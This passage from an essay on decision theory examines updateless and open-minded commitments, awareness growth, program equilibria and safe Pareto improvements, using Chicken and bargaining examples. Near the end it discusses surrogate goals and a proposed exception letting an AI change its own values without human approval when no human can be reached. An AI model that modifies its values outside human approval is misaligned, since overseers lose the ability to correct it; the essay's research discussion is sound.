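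Let *S* be the set of everything the agent could update on. Each possible commitment is to ignore some subset of *S*. Suppose *S* contains three items: the other driver's move, the record of earlier drivers, and the state of the road. There are then 2³ = 8 possible commitments. If Alice ignores nothing, she is fully updateful, and if she ignores all three items, she does the same thing in every case. She could also ignore only the other driver's move, and still consult the record and slow down on ice.

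Some of the eight are more updateless than others. An agent that ignores both the move and the record is more updateless than one that ignores only the move. But an agent that ignores only the move is neither more nor less updateless than one that ignores only the record. So it makes no sense to ask only how updateless an agent should be, and two agents that are equally cautious about information may ignore quite different things.

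A real agent can't list every item in *S*, because there are infinitely many. It has to commit to a finite program that accepts or rejects incoming information. The program might be as simple as one that rejects any message containing the word "dare", or as complex as a copy of the agent's whole reasoning. A simple program is easy to predict but will make crude mistakes. A sophisticated one can judge each message by its content, but a clever opponent may be able to influence it just as it would have influenced the agent.

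The agent also has to learn about the filters before it can choose one. What a filter would accept is a logical fact too, and the agent may be better off not acting on it. At each stage, the agent must decide whether to examine a filter further or to stop and commit. The model makes that decision explicit but gives no rule for making it, and Soto came to doubt that refining the model would help. He concluded that an agent has to look at particular kinds of information and judge which are safe, even though some of the items in *S* are possibilities it has never thought of.

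## Revising a commitment when a new possibility comes to mind

An agent that is uncertain about a hypothesis has given it a probability, whereas one that is unaware of the hypothesis has never thought of it and so has no probability to revise. For example, a board game player may be unsure whether a rule allows a certain move, or may never have heard of the rule.

Conditionalisation can resolve a doubt, but it only moves probability among possibilities the agent already has in mind. If Alice takes it for granted that every other driver is a perfect predictor, she gives that a probability of 1, and conditionalising on an observation can't lower it. To start doubting it, she needs awareness growth, which means thinking of a possibility that hadn't occurred to her before.

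The earlier an agent commits, the less time it has had to think of what might matter. Macé and colleagues worry about this with early advanced AI systems. An agent that others know to be updateless has an advantage in a commitment race, so an early system might commit itself before it has thought of, say, its bargaining partners' standards of fairness.

Alice could reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that covers whatever she has overlooked. If she assumes that always daring would cause a crash in every such case, she should commit to it only if she gives those cases less than 10% probability. But she has no basis for that assumption because she doesn't know what the cases are. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, doubt that a catch-all is well defined for an agent that can't say what the agent has left out. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models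 an agent that knows it is unaware of something, and notes that such an agent can't simply shift a little probability onto the missing hypotheses, because it doesn't know which they are. A catch-all may make Alice more cautious beforehand, but she still has to decide what to do once a particular possibility occurs to her.

### Keeping the plan or revising it

A closed-minded updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to the plan it chose at the start. This makes it consistent over time, but it will follow a plan that it would never have chosen had it known all the possibilities. If it learns of a rule that forbids its next move, it can't follow the plan and needs some other way to decide.

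Macé and colleagues propose an open-minded alternative. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it does two things:

1. It works out what prior it should have had at the start, by its present lights, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.
2. It follows the policy that was best by that prior, choosing among the policies that fit what it has already done.

This differs from updating. The agent adds the new possibility to its prior but doesn't use what it has observed since the start as evidence for or against that possibility, so it is still updateless, with a better prior.

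In their example, the other driver in Chicken is either a perfect predictor or stubborn, as before, but Alice has never thought of the stubborn type. She expects any driver to foresee her policy and swerve, so she plans to always dare. Then she sees the other driver dare, and it occurs to her that he might dare whatever her policy is.

She now has to decide what probability *p* she should have assigned to that type at the start. The calculation is then the same as when she knew of both types from the beginning, so she swerves if *p* is more than 1/10 and dares otherwise. The table shows what three versions of Alice do when the other driver dares, and the expected value of each policy under the revised prior.

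| | Revised prior is 5% | Revised prior is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Updateful** | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |
| **Closed-minded** | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −2 |
| **Open-minded** | Dares, −0.5 | Swerves, −1 |

By the revised prior, the open-minded policy is at least as good as either of the others in both columns. But it doesn't always prevent a crash. At 5%, Alice still dares, even though this driver must be stubborn. The policy lets her revise a plan that was bad because she had overlooked something, but she must still follow a plan that was good by the right prior, even when it turns out badly.

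### Making an opponent think of something

Suppose the other driver is a predictor after all, and he foresees that Alice's revised prior will be 20%. If he swerves, she never thinks of the stubborn type and dares, so he gets −1. If he dares, she thinks of the stubborn type and swerves, so he gets 0. He therefore dares so that she will think of the stubborn type, and she gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable in this sense if, for some priors and some type of opponent, two conditions hold. First, the opponent's best policy increases the agent's awareness. Second, the agent's best policies after that increase earn it strictly less against that type of opponent than its best policies from before, when both are judged from its new state of awareness.

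Alice could avoid exploitation by being closed-minded, or by being open-minded except when revising her policy would make her exploitable. In this game, either approach means daring, and a predictor who foresees it will swerve. But she will also dare against a stubborn driver. If her revised prior gives a 20% chance that the other driver is stubborn, daring is worth −2, while giving way is worth −1. At 50%, daring is worth −5.

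Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent can't always both follow a policy that is best by its revised prior and be immune to this kind of exploitation. The two conflict when an opponent can gain by making the agent aware of something, and the agent's new policy does worse against that opponent but is still best over all the opponents it might have met. In Chicken, this happens whenever *p* is above 1/10. Below that, Alice dares anyway, so her opponent can't exploit her this way.

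They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior. If Alice endorses that prior, the calculation already includes what she loses to predictors, and she would give those losses too much weight if she refused to be exploited no matter what else she lost. She is also no worse off than if she had known everything from the start. If she had always assigned the stubborn type a probability of 20%, she would have planned to give way, and predictors would have dared against her too.

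This is persuasive as long as the opponent doesn't choose which possibilities Alice sees. One of the three authors argued that open-mindedness gives others a reason to make an agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know at the outset. But an opponent might mention the one possibility that makes Alice yield and leave out another that would have restored her confidence. Although each addition would improve her prior if made along with the rest, adding only the ones he suggests could leave her with a worse prior than the one she began with.

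Kokotajlo objected that the commitment race would continue, because agents would commit to strategies that others hadn't thought of, expecting those others to revise their priors and give way. He allowed that influencing a revised prior is probably harder than influencing beliefs that respond to all evidence, and the example supports this. Once Alice has thought of stubborn drivers and settled on 5%, she won't yield however many drivers dare. The tactic is also risky for anyone who can't predict her. A driver who thinks she will give way with probability *s* expects −10(1 − *s*) from daring and −1 from swerving, so he should dare only if *s* is above 90%. Open-mindedness therefore reduces the opportunities for bullying, but a well-informed bully can still exploit those that remain.

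Alice may also have reason to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues mention that revising takes computation, and that an agent might fear ending up with beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. This last reason restores the pressure to commit early, because an open-minded agent that expects others to respond to a fixed policy will want to fix its own before they study it.

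### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski gave a different argument for the approach in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that a coin lands tails and Omega asks the agent for $100. The agent pays, but Omega returns every week, forever, with the same request about the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 each week that the agent would have paid on tails. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.)

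The original calculation is the same every week. After 100 weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 and would have received $1 million if the coin had landed heads. By its prior, the policy is worth $495,000, as much as a hundred muggings on different digits. With different digits, the agent collects about half the rewards, but with a single coin that landed tails, it pays every time and receives nothing. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega uses a digit of pi.

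Several commenters did not feel this way. One thought the case was similar to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the story mainly persuades people who already agree with him.

He thought a second example was stronger. In it, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to choose updatefully. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth. It will keep refusing even after a lifetime on Earth without seeing a lizard, because what it sees doesn't change which policy was best by its prior. An updateful agent can ignore the lizards once it knows it is on Earth.

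This is the difficulty that No-mega raised for the original mugging, but Demski draws a more general lesson from it. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior contains many strange worlds. One objection is that worlds rewarding a given act might cancel out against worlds punishing it. Demski doubted that everything would cancel, though he admitted that he had overstated how badly an updateless agent would do. The standard verdict that such an agent pays Omega therefore assumes a prior with no interfering possibilities, and the story of the mugging doesn't explain how the agent got such a prior.

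A possible remedy is to let the agent update slowly. At time *t*, it chooses updatelessly, using the prior it would have had after learning everything it observed up to an earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f* grows without limit. Suppose *t* is in weeks, *f*(*t*) is *t*/50, and the agent learns in week 1 that the coin landed tails. It pays for 49 weeks, which costs $4,900, and refuses from week 50. If a new coin were tossed each week, the agent would keep paying, because it would never have had time to update on the latest toss. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this rule, but the rule does show that an agent can gain something from being updateless without supporting the same unreal branch forever.

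His other suggestion is to treat the branches as parties to a bargain. In his example, Omega will come five times, and the agent starts with $500 and maximizes the product of its final amounts on heads and on tails.

| Times the agent pays | Ends with on heads | Ends with on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
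| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent should pay twice, but this follows from the Nash solution only if each branch would have had nothing without a deal. If the agent would refuse every time without a deal, each branch keeps its $500, the tails branch can only lose by paying, and there is no bargain to make. Demski notices that the mugged branch gains nothing from the trade and asks the reader to imagine the payments as part of some larger agreement. The table therefore illustrates how an agent might pay sometimes, but doesn't yet give it a reason to pay.

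### Learning which prior is right

Demski's deeper argument is about where priors come from. His imagined critic says that an updateless agent departs from what looks best in its situation only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that the agent has a reason according to its *prior*, which is a good reason only if the prior is good. He compares the agent to an AI whose designers want it to use the human prior but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and use it, even if a 50/50 mixture of the two recommended something else. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

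In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Slepnev asked why this requires any departure from updateless choice, when an ordinary updateless agent can adopt the policy "find out which is right, then act on it". Demski replied with the example of an AI that is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows but can find out. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2, and in either world it can make 90 units' worth of puppies or 100 units' worth of rainbows.

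| Policy | People value only what exists in their own world | People value what exists in both possible worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Find out, then make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the left column, Slepnev is right and the AI learns. In the right column, rainbow lovers also care about rainbows in the world where people love puppies, so the AI does best according to its prior by making rainbows everywhere, whatever it learns. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Slepnev wasn't sure they made sense, but Demski's position doesn't require them to, because he argues that a broad prior will contain a lot of nonsense and that an agent that can't learn has no way to get rid of it.

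A commenter raised the trade-off Soto had described, since nobody can guarantee that changing one's prior is safe when others may exploit the change. Demski accepted this but answered that an agent could still take the offer a limited number of times and secure part of the gain. That is a fair reply for an agent that faces many similar offers, but it helps less in Chicken, where a single crash may end the game.

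### When the new idea comes from reasoning

Kokotajlo's other objection was that the same problem returns for logical evidence. An agent can set aside its observations and reconstruct the prior it should have had, but it does so using everything it has since worked out. Suppose Alice first thinks of a mathematical statement at the same moment she finds a proof of it. To be open-minded in a mugging about that statement, she has to ask what probability she would have given it if she had thought of it without the proof, and there is no accepted way to answer that. One author replied that this is a difficulty for every decision theory that relies on logical priors, not just for open-mindedness.

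The reply is correct, but in a commitment race much of what matters is logical. For example, Alice went from 5% to 20% when she noticed that Bob had a reason to commit early. If she had never conceived of this possibility, then as an open-minded agent she revises her prior and gives way, but if she inferred it from ideas she already had, then as an agent that is updateless about logic she ignores it and dares. Her choice depends on which description fits, and that is hard to say. Kokotajlo did find it plausible that being updateless about observations alone makes the problem somewhat less severe.

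In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call the starting point of an agent that is still learning mathematics "terrible", since a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. They would like such an agent to behave as if it had updated whenever that does it no harm. In their example, Omega uses a biased coin, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the one that counts. The agent pays $10 on heads and receives $100 on tails if Omega judges that it would have paid on heads.

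Suppose Omega asks only what the agent would have done after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should use those tosses to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if that chance is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten tosses, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay no matter which series it saw. An updateless agent with a good prior does the right thing in both versions. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to get the same result for logical uncertainty, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its mind by thinking.

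Macé and colleagues acknowledge that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary, or may rest on principles it would reject on reflection. They want agents to be able to reopen a commitment when they discover better principles for setting priors, but they leave this for later work and aren't certain that such principles exist. An agent that revises its principles needs some standard for judging the new ones, and an opponent who can influence that standard can influence the commitment.

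### No agreed rule for new beliefs

Open-mindedness depends on there being a prior that Alice should have had. The best-known proposal for finding it is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced in 2013. Under this rule, if an agent becomes aware of something new and learns nothing else, the ratios between the probabilities of its old hypotheses should stay the same. Suppose someone thinks tonight's film is twice as likely to be in German as in French, and then realizes it might be a drama, a genre they hadn't considered. They should still think German is twice as likely as French.

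Even if this rule is right, it doesn't help Alice much. It governs the ratios between old hypotheses, and she had only one, that every driver is a predictor. The rule doesn't determine how much probability to give the new hypothesis, so it permits both 5% and 20%. The formal model in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) also places no constraint on an agent's new beliefs if the agent had given no probability to becoming aware of the new idea.

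The rule also fails in some cases that it does cover. Pettigrew recounts a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* A guest in a shared flat hears singing in the shower and gives a probability of 1/2 to the landlord and 1/2 to her friend, who is a tenant. The probability that the singer is *a tenant* is therefore 1/2. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep "landlord" as probable as "my friend" and as probable as "a tenant". "My friend" and "a tenant" must then still be equally probable, so she must give probability 0 to the singer being another tenant, even though she now thinks there may be one.

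Steele and Stefánsson add cases in which a new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. When another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party, an affair becomes less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

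Alice's dispute with Bob over $100 has the same structure. Suppose she knows only Nash's rule, and so thinks that a driver who demands $38.20 is nine times as likely to be a bully as to be fair-minded. She should revise that ratio when she hears of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, under which a fair-minded Bob would demand exactly $38.20. If she kept it, she would end up in the conflict that awareness growth could have prevented.

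A defender of the rule can divide such cases into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the idea, keeping all the old ratios, and then updates on the evidence it provides. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) allows that beliefs measured after awareness has grown may reflect both steps, but adds that the mere existence of a concept can be evidence about possibilities the agent already knew about. Steele and Stefánsson reject the division as artificial. In their view, an agent that becomes aware of something replaces its whole set of possibilities, and no clear line separates the beliefs this affects from those it does not.

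Their argument is a problem for open-mindedness as well as for reverse Bayesianism. An open-minded agent is supposed to revise its prior when its awareness grows but not when it receives evidence, so it needs the distinction that they say is missing. In the simple game of Chicken, the distinction is clear enough, because Alice can ask what share of drivers she should have expected to be stubborn before she saw anyone dare. When the new idea changes how she understands the old ones, she may have no such question to ask.

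If she falls back on treating all possibilities as equally likely, her answer depends on how she counts them. In Pettigrew's example, a person assigns probability 1/3 each to a friend being liberal, centrist or conservative. On learning that liberals divide into two schools, they might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, which raises the probability of "liberal" from 1/3 to 1/2. Similarly, if Alice counts predictors and stubborn drivers as one kind each, she assigns 1/2 to the stubborn type and swerves. If she distinguishes ten kinds of driver who would respond to her policy, she assigns only 1/11 to the stubborn type and dares.

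Pettigrew examines six arguments for conditionalisation to see what each implies when awareness grows. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for new possibilities. One permits any new beliefs, another uses the old beliefs to constrain the new ones modestly, and the third constrains them more strictly than he finds plausible. He concludes that rationality restricts an agent's response to a new idea much less than its response to new evidence. Philosophers who think every body of evidence supports exactly one set of probabilities can avoid this conclusion, since on their view there is always a prior that Alice should have had. For everyone else, two open-minded agents could think of the same possibility at the same moment, assign it probabilities of 5% and 20%, and adopt opposite policies without either breaking a rule.

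## Commitments that limit the damage

Even if careful agents can still make incompatible commitments, they may be able to plan ahead to make clashes rarer or less harmful. They could make their commitments depend on each other's, refuse bad terms only some of the time, agree on a less damaging substitute for conflict, or keep the right to withdraw for a while.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

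Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) includes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects, so each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other program defects and that player gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

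The same method works in Chicken. If Alice and Bob both submit "swerve if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise dare", each gets −1/2, and a driver who submits anything else gets −1 at best. But Chicken has other program equilibria. For example, Alice's program could always dare, and Bob's could swerve against a program that always dares and dare against any other. Alice then gets 0 and Bob gets −1, and neither can gain by switching programs.

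Game theorists have generalized this point in results known as folk theorems. With suitable conditional commitments, any payoffs the game allows can occur in some equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee −1 by swerving, so the equilibria range from Alice's best outcome to Bob's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that choosing one of these equilibria may require the players to agree on what would have happened without a deal.

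Players who don't agree on this can still clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Each person gets 3 from meeting in their own favourite slot, 1 from meeting in the other's, and nothing if the assistants name different slots. One possible program demands its owner's slot but gives way if the other program demands the other slot unconditionally. Suppose each person thinks the other will submit this program with probability *b*, and otherwise an unconditional demand. Making an unconditional demand is then worth 3*b*, while always giving way is worth 1. If *b* is above 1/3 for both, both submit unconditional demands. They never meet, even though the programs can read each other perfectly, because neither program is written to give way.

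Program equilibrium doesn't remove the original problem, because each player here has still made a naive choice from their prior. The players also avoid a commitment race only because they submit their programs simultaneously. Readable programs can even make such a race worse, because they make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* observes.

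The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Its April 2026 research agenda describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because each AI takes time to verify what the other has done, their demands can cross like the letters in Schelling's example. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if it discovers an incompatible one. But if others know that an AI will withdraw, they have a reason to demand more, so each AI may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

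### Revealing information on conditions

Some conflicts happen because one side can't prove how strong it is. In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, state A offered $30, which a state B with a low cost of war refused, so war followed 20% of the time. If B could prove its cost, A would offer $45 to a low-cost B and $30 to a high-cost one. They would never fight, and A would expect $67 instead of $62.

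But the proof may reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose army may be strong or weak. Inspectors could verify its strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Its rival won't attack either place while it has to guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, the rival would know where to strike. A strong country may therefore turn the inspectors away, and if the rival thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it will offer too little and the two countries will go to war.

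The proposed solution is for each country to reveal its secrets only to a rival that has bound itself not to exploit them. Each player chooses a commitment device, which may be a program, and the devices work as follows:

1. Each device reveals its owner's private information to any player who uses the agreed device, and to nobody else.
2. If everyone uses the agreed device, they all carry out a joint plan based on what they have revealed.
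3. If one player uses a different device, the others share their information with each other and punish that player, who learns none of it.

The secrecy in the third step matters because some punishments work only on a player who doesn't know what the others know. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are possible in the game and each player, given its own private information, expects at least as much as it would get while being punished. Every efficient outcome meets these conditions, so with these devices private information doesn't have to lead to war.

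The theorem assumes that the players start from a common prior about one another's private information, that nobody can fake a disclosure, and that the devices can read each other. It therefore doesn't cover the crash between two drivers who each estimated 5%, since neither had a secret that would have corrected the other's estimate. It also doesn't determine which of the many equilibria the players will choose. The players choose their devices simultaneously, as in Tennenholtz's model, so nobody can gain by hurrying.

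Another weakness is that the devices in the theorem recognise only exact copies of one another, so two countries with the same intentions but slightly different devices would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct programs that don't depend on exact copies, but the equilibrium is slightly weaker because a player might gain a very small amount by switching.

### Refusing some of the time

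A responder can also discourage excessive demands without reading anyone's code. In the dispute over $100, Alice demands $66.67 under Nash's rule, while Bob thinks her fair share is $61.80, following the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. They lose the whole $100 if he always refuses, but she has no reason to ask for less if he always accepts.

Suppose he accepts her demand with a probability just under

0.618/0.667 ≈ 92.7%.

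Alice then expects slightly less than the 0.618 she would get by asking for $61.80. She gains nothing by demanding more than Bob considers fair, but the chance of a breakdown is only about 7%. If Bob makes the demand instead and asks for $38.20, Alice can protect her own standard of fairness in the same way by accepting with a probability just under 0.577/0.618, or about 93.4%.

The rule for larger demands is the same. If Alice demands a payoff of *d*, Bob accepts with a probability just under 0.618/*d*.

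| Alice demands | Bob accepts with probability just under | Alice expects just under | Bob expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| $66.67 | 92.7% | 0.618 | 0.535 |
| $80 | 77.3% | 0.618 | 0.345 |
| $90 | 68.7% | 0.618 | 0.217 |

The closer the two agents' standards of fairness are, the smaller the risk of losing everything. Agents who disagree only slightly will nearly always make a deal, a large improvement on the certain breakdown in Kokotajlo's story. An Alice who knows Bob's policy and cares only about her payoff will ask for $61.80, which guarantees a deal.

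Bob's policy doesn't depend on how likely he thinks Alice is to insist, so it depends less on his prior than a decision to dare in Chicken does. But he needs to know what she would get without a deal. If she would get 0.3 and he wrongly thinks she would get nothing, her demand of $66.67 is worth about 0.640 to her, and she gains by insisting. To prevent this, he would have to accept less than 86.7% of the time.

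He also has to keep to the policy after he hears her demand, when he would get 0.577 by accepting for certain and only 0.535 by following the policy. If Alice can foresee that he will give in, she will commit to her demand before he binds himself, so Bob has a reason to adopt the policy early. But once he has adopted it, she gains nothing by rushing to commit. A race to adopt such policies is also much less dangerous than a race to make demands, because two agents that both adopt them in time will usually still reach a deal.

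The policy can fail against someone who objects to the policy itself. Alice might commit to punishing anyone who doesn't fully accept what she considers fair, including people who refuse only 7% of the time. Bob could punish agents that do this, and the dispute would move from how to divide the money to how to treat disagreement about dividing it. Whether Alice would make such a commitment depends on how she expects Bob to respond, so priors matter at this level too.

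### A cheaper substitute for the crash

A safe Pareto improvement changes how a game is played so that every party does at least as well as it would have in the original game, however that game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. If both commissions demand it and send armies, the countries fight a devastating war, with a payoff of −3 for each.

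The two governments can do better without knowing what their commissions will decide. Each government forbids its commission to raise an army and tells it to treat a clash of *unarmed* demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions' instructions then give them the same choice and payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and each government gets a payoff of 1.

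Chicken allows a similar arrangement. Suppose Alice and Bob let programs drive their cars, and the two owners install a barrier that stops both cars if neither swerves. Each owner loses 2 if the cars hit the barrier but would lose 10 in a crash. The owners instruct their programs to treat hitting the barrier as a loss of 10, so the programs dare exactly when they would have dared without the barrier. If both dare, each owner loses 2 instead of 10, and every other outcome stays the same.

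The instruction to treat the barrier as a crash is essential, because a program that goes by the actual harm should dare whenever the other driver has less than a 1/3 chance of daring, compared with 1/19 before. The table shows the outcomes in the equilibrium where both drivers dare with the same probability.

| | Each driver dares | Both dare | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No barrier | 5.3% of the time | 0.3% of the time | −0.526 |
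| Barrier, treated as costing 10 | 5.3% of the time | 0.3% of the time | −0.504 |
| Barrier, treated as costing 2 | 33.3% of the time | 11.1% of the time | −0.667 |

A safer road therefore makes both drivers worse off if it also makes them more willing to dare, so the improvement is safe only if that willingness stays the same.

If it does, the owners don't need a view about what their own programs will do. Suppose each thinks there is only a 1% chance that the other's program will dare, and so values daring at −0.1. Neither would agree to toss a coin for who swerves, since the toss is worth −0.5. But both would agree to the barrier, which raises the value of daring to −0.02. Both programs then dare, and the owners lose 2 each instead of 10, even though their estimates are still incompatible.

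Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an act that is worse than some other act whatever the other side does, and that removing such acts doesn't affect their choices. In the desert example, this rules out the unarmed acts in the original game. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are plausible for a program that is given only the payoffs, but less so for a human commission that knows the war isn't real.

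Sometimes the players have no barrier, and every outcome except the crash already gives them the highest combined payoff the game allows. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this case by bringing in an outside investor. Alice and Bob agree to both swerve on the road and to play Chicken with cards marked "dare" and "swerve" instead. They then pay each other so that each gets the payoff the same choices would have given on the road. If both cards read "dare", each driver instead pays 9.5 to the investor and ends up with −10. The investor buys the right to this payment in advance, and the drivers split the money equally.

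An investor who thinks each driver will play "dare" with probability 1/19 would pay up to 19/361, or about 0.053. If the drivers do play that way, each one's average payoff rises from −0.526 to −0.5. Only the investor needs a prior, because any price above zero leaves the drivers better off. The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, and the investor must not be able to influence their choices. The price also has to stay secret until the drivers have played, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks a clash is.

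### Whether each side would agree to it

One side may refuse an arrangement that would leave both better off, for fear that the other will take advantage. For example, an owner who accepts the barrier unconditionally invites the other to submit a program that always dares. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each program play the new game if the other program does the same, and dare otherwise. They prove that players can reach any safe Pareto improvement in some program equilibrium, as long as the original game would give each player at least what the others could hold it to by punishing it.

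That result leaves open whether agents will choose this equilibrium, which is the question DiGiovanni and colleagues take up. Their agents have probabilities for what program the other will submit, possibly inaccurate ones, and pick the program that is best by those probabilities. They can submit a program that renegotiates:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it does what it would have done anyway.
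2. If so, it works out how the two programs would have acted without renegotiation.
3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, it carries out its part. Otherwise it does what it would have done anyway.

If an agent is certain that others won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, it never expects to lose by using a program that renegotiates. If the two programs don't agree on an improvement, it gets what it would have got without renegotiating, and if they do, it gets at least as much.

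The two sides still have to propose the same improvement. If Alice's and Bob's programs both predict a crash, each might propose that the other player swerve instead. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem. In experiments on tens of thousands of random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such improvements much more common but tended to make them harder to agree on, since payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

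DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent is willing to add enough outcomes to its set to guarantee each side at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome makes one side better off without making the other worse off.

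In Chicken, the worst efficient outcome for Bob is to swerve while Alice dares, which is worth −1. Alice can safely offer him −1 as a fallback, because he could get that by yielding. An offer of −1/2 would encourage him to dare, because clashing with her would then be better for him than yielding. So each can fall back to −1 instead of −10. They don't need a barrier to do this, since a joint lottery in which both swerve with probability 18/19 and crash with probability 1/19 is worth exactly −1 to each.

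Agents can't count on doing better than this minimum, and in some disputes it is worth nothing. When Alice and Bob divide $100, one efficient outcome gives Alice everything and another gives Bob everything, so the minimum for each is zero, the same as if they fail to agree. The guarantee would matter for Kokotajlo's two AIs, whose dispute over fairness ended in a war that presumably left both worse off than surrender would have.

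Agents may also raise their demands because they know about the fallback. If each driver loses only 1 in a clash, daring is never worse than swerving, and it is better against a driver who swerves. Both may then always dare and get −1 each, compared with −0.526 on average in the equilibrium without a fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and expects agents to join an arrangement only if joining doesn't lead the other side to demand more.

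The agenda distinguishes two versions of that condition. An agent satisfies participation independence if it demands no more from someone who joins than it would have demanded from them if they had stayed out. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would stay out. An agent that demands 60% from everyone satisfies the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that nobody would join. The model in DiGiovanni and colleagues satisfies the first, but researchers disagree about whether agents also need the second. The Chicken example suggests that the second matters, because drivers who always dare treat everyone alike and still waste much of the benefit.

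### What could rule the option out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it doesn't consider this certain enough to rely on. Its agenda distinguishes two ways AIs could lose this option. They may be able to carry out an improvement but no longer have a reason to agree to it, or an earlier decision by an AI or its developers may prevent them from carrying it out.

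The first problem could arise because the theory's assumptions fail. An agent might expect others to bargain harder against anyone known to accept fallbacks, without looking closely at the terms. It might be unable to verify how another agent would have behaved if it had refused to join. The published results also depend on agents committing independently, whereas in a race each hopes to influence the other by committing first. The center reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says it still needs to check. It also wants to revise the 2024 paper's program for guaranteeing the minimum, because the program offers its fallback too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation.

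The order of commitments matters most for another kind of safe Pareto improvement, the surrogate goal. An AI gives its successor an extra goal, such as keeping some worthless token intact, and the successor gives in to threats against the token as readily as to threats against what the AI values. The bully in the earlier example could destroy something worth 100 to its target but would lose 10 by doing so. If it would lose only 9 by destroying the token, and the target is just as likely to give in, the bully will threaten the token instead. When it carries out the threat, it loses 9 instead of 10, and the target loses nothing it originally cared about.

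An AI that fixes its demands first, knowing that future threats will target the token, has little to lose by demanding too much, whereas a successor that already cares about the token does have something to lose. The agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments. This gives agents a reason to commit early, though this particular commitment reduces harm. An agent that rushes to fix its demands may rule out surrogate goals before learning about them.

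Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. In the center's example, they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve the change, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. Developers might reasonably hesitate to add even this narrow exception, because it would let an AI change its own values.

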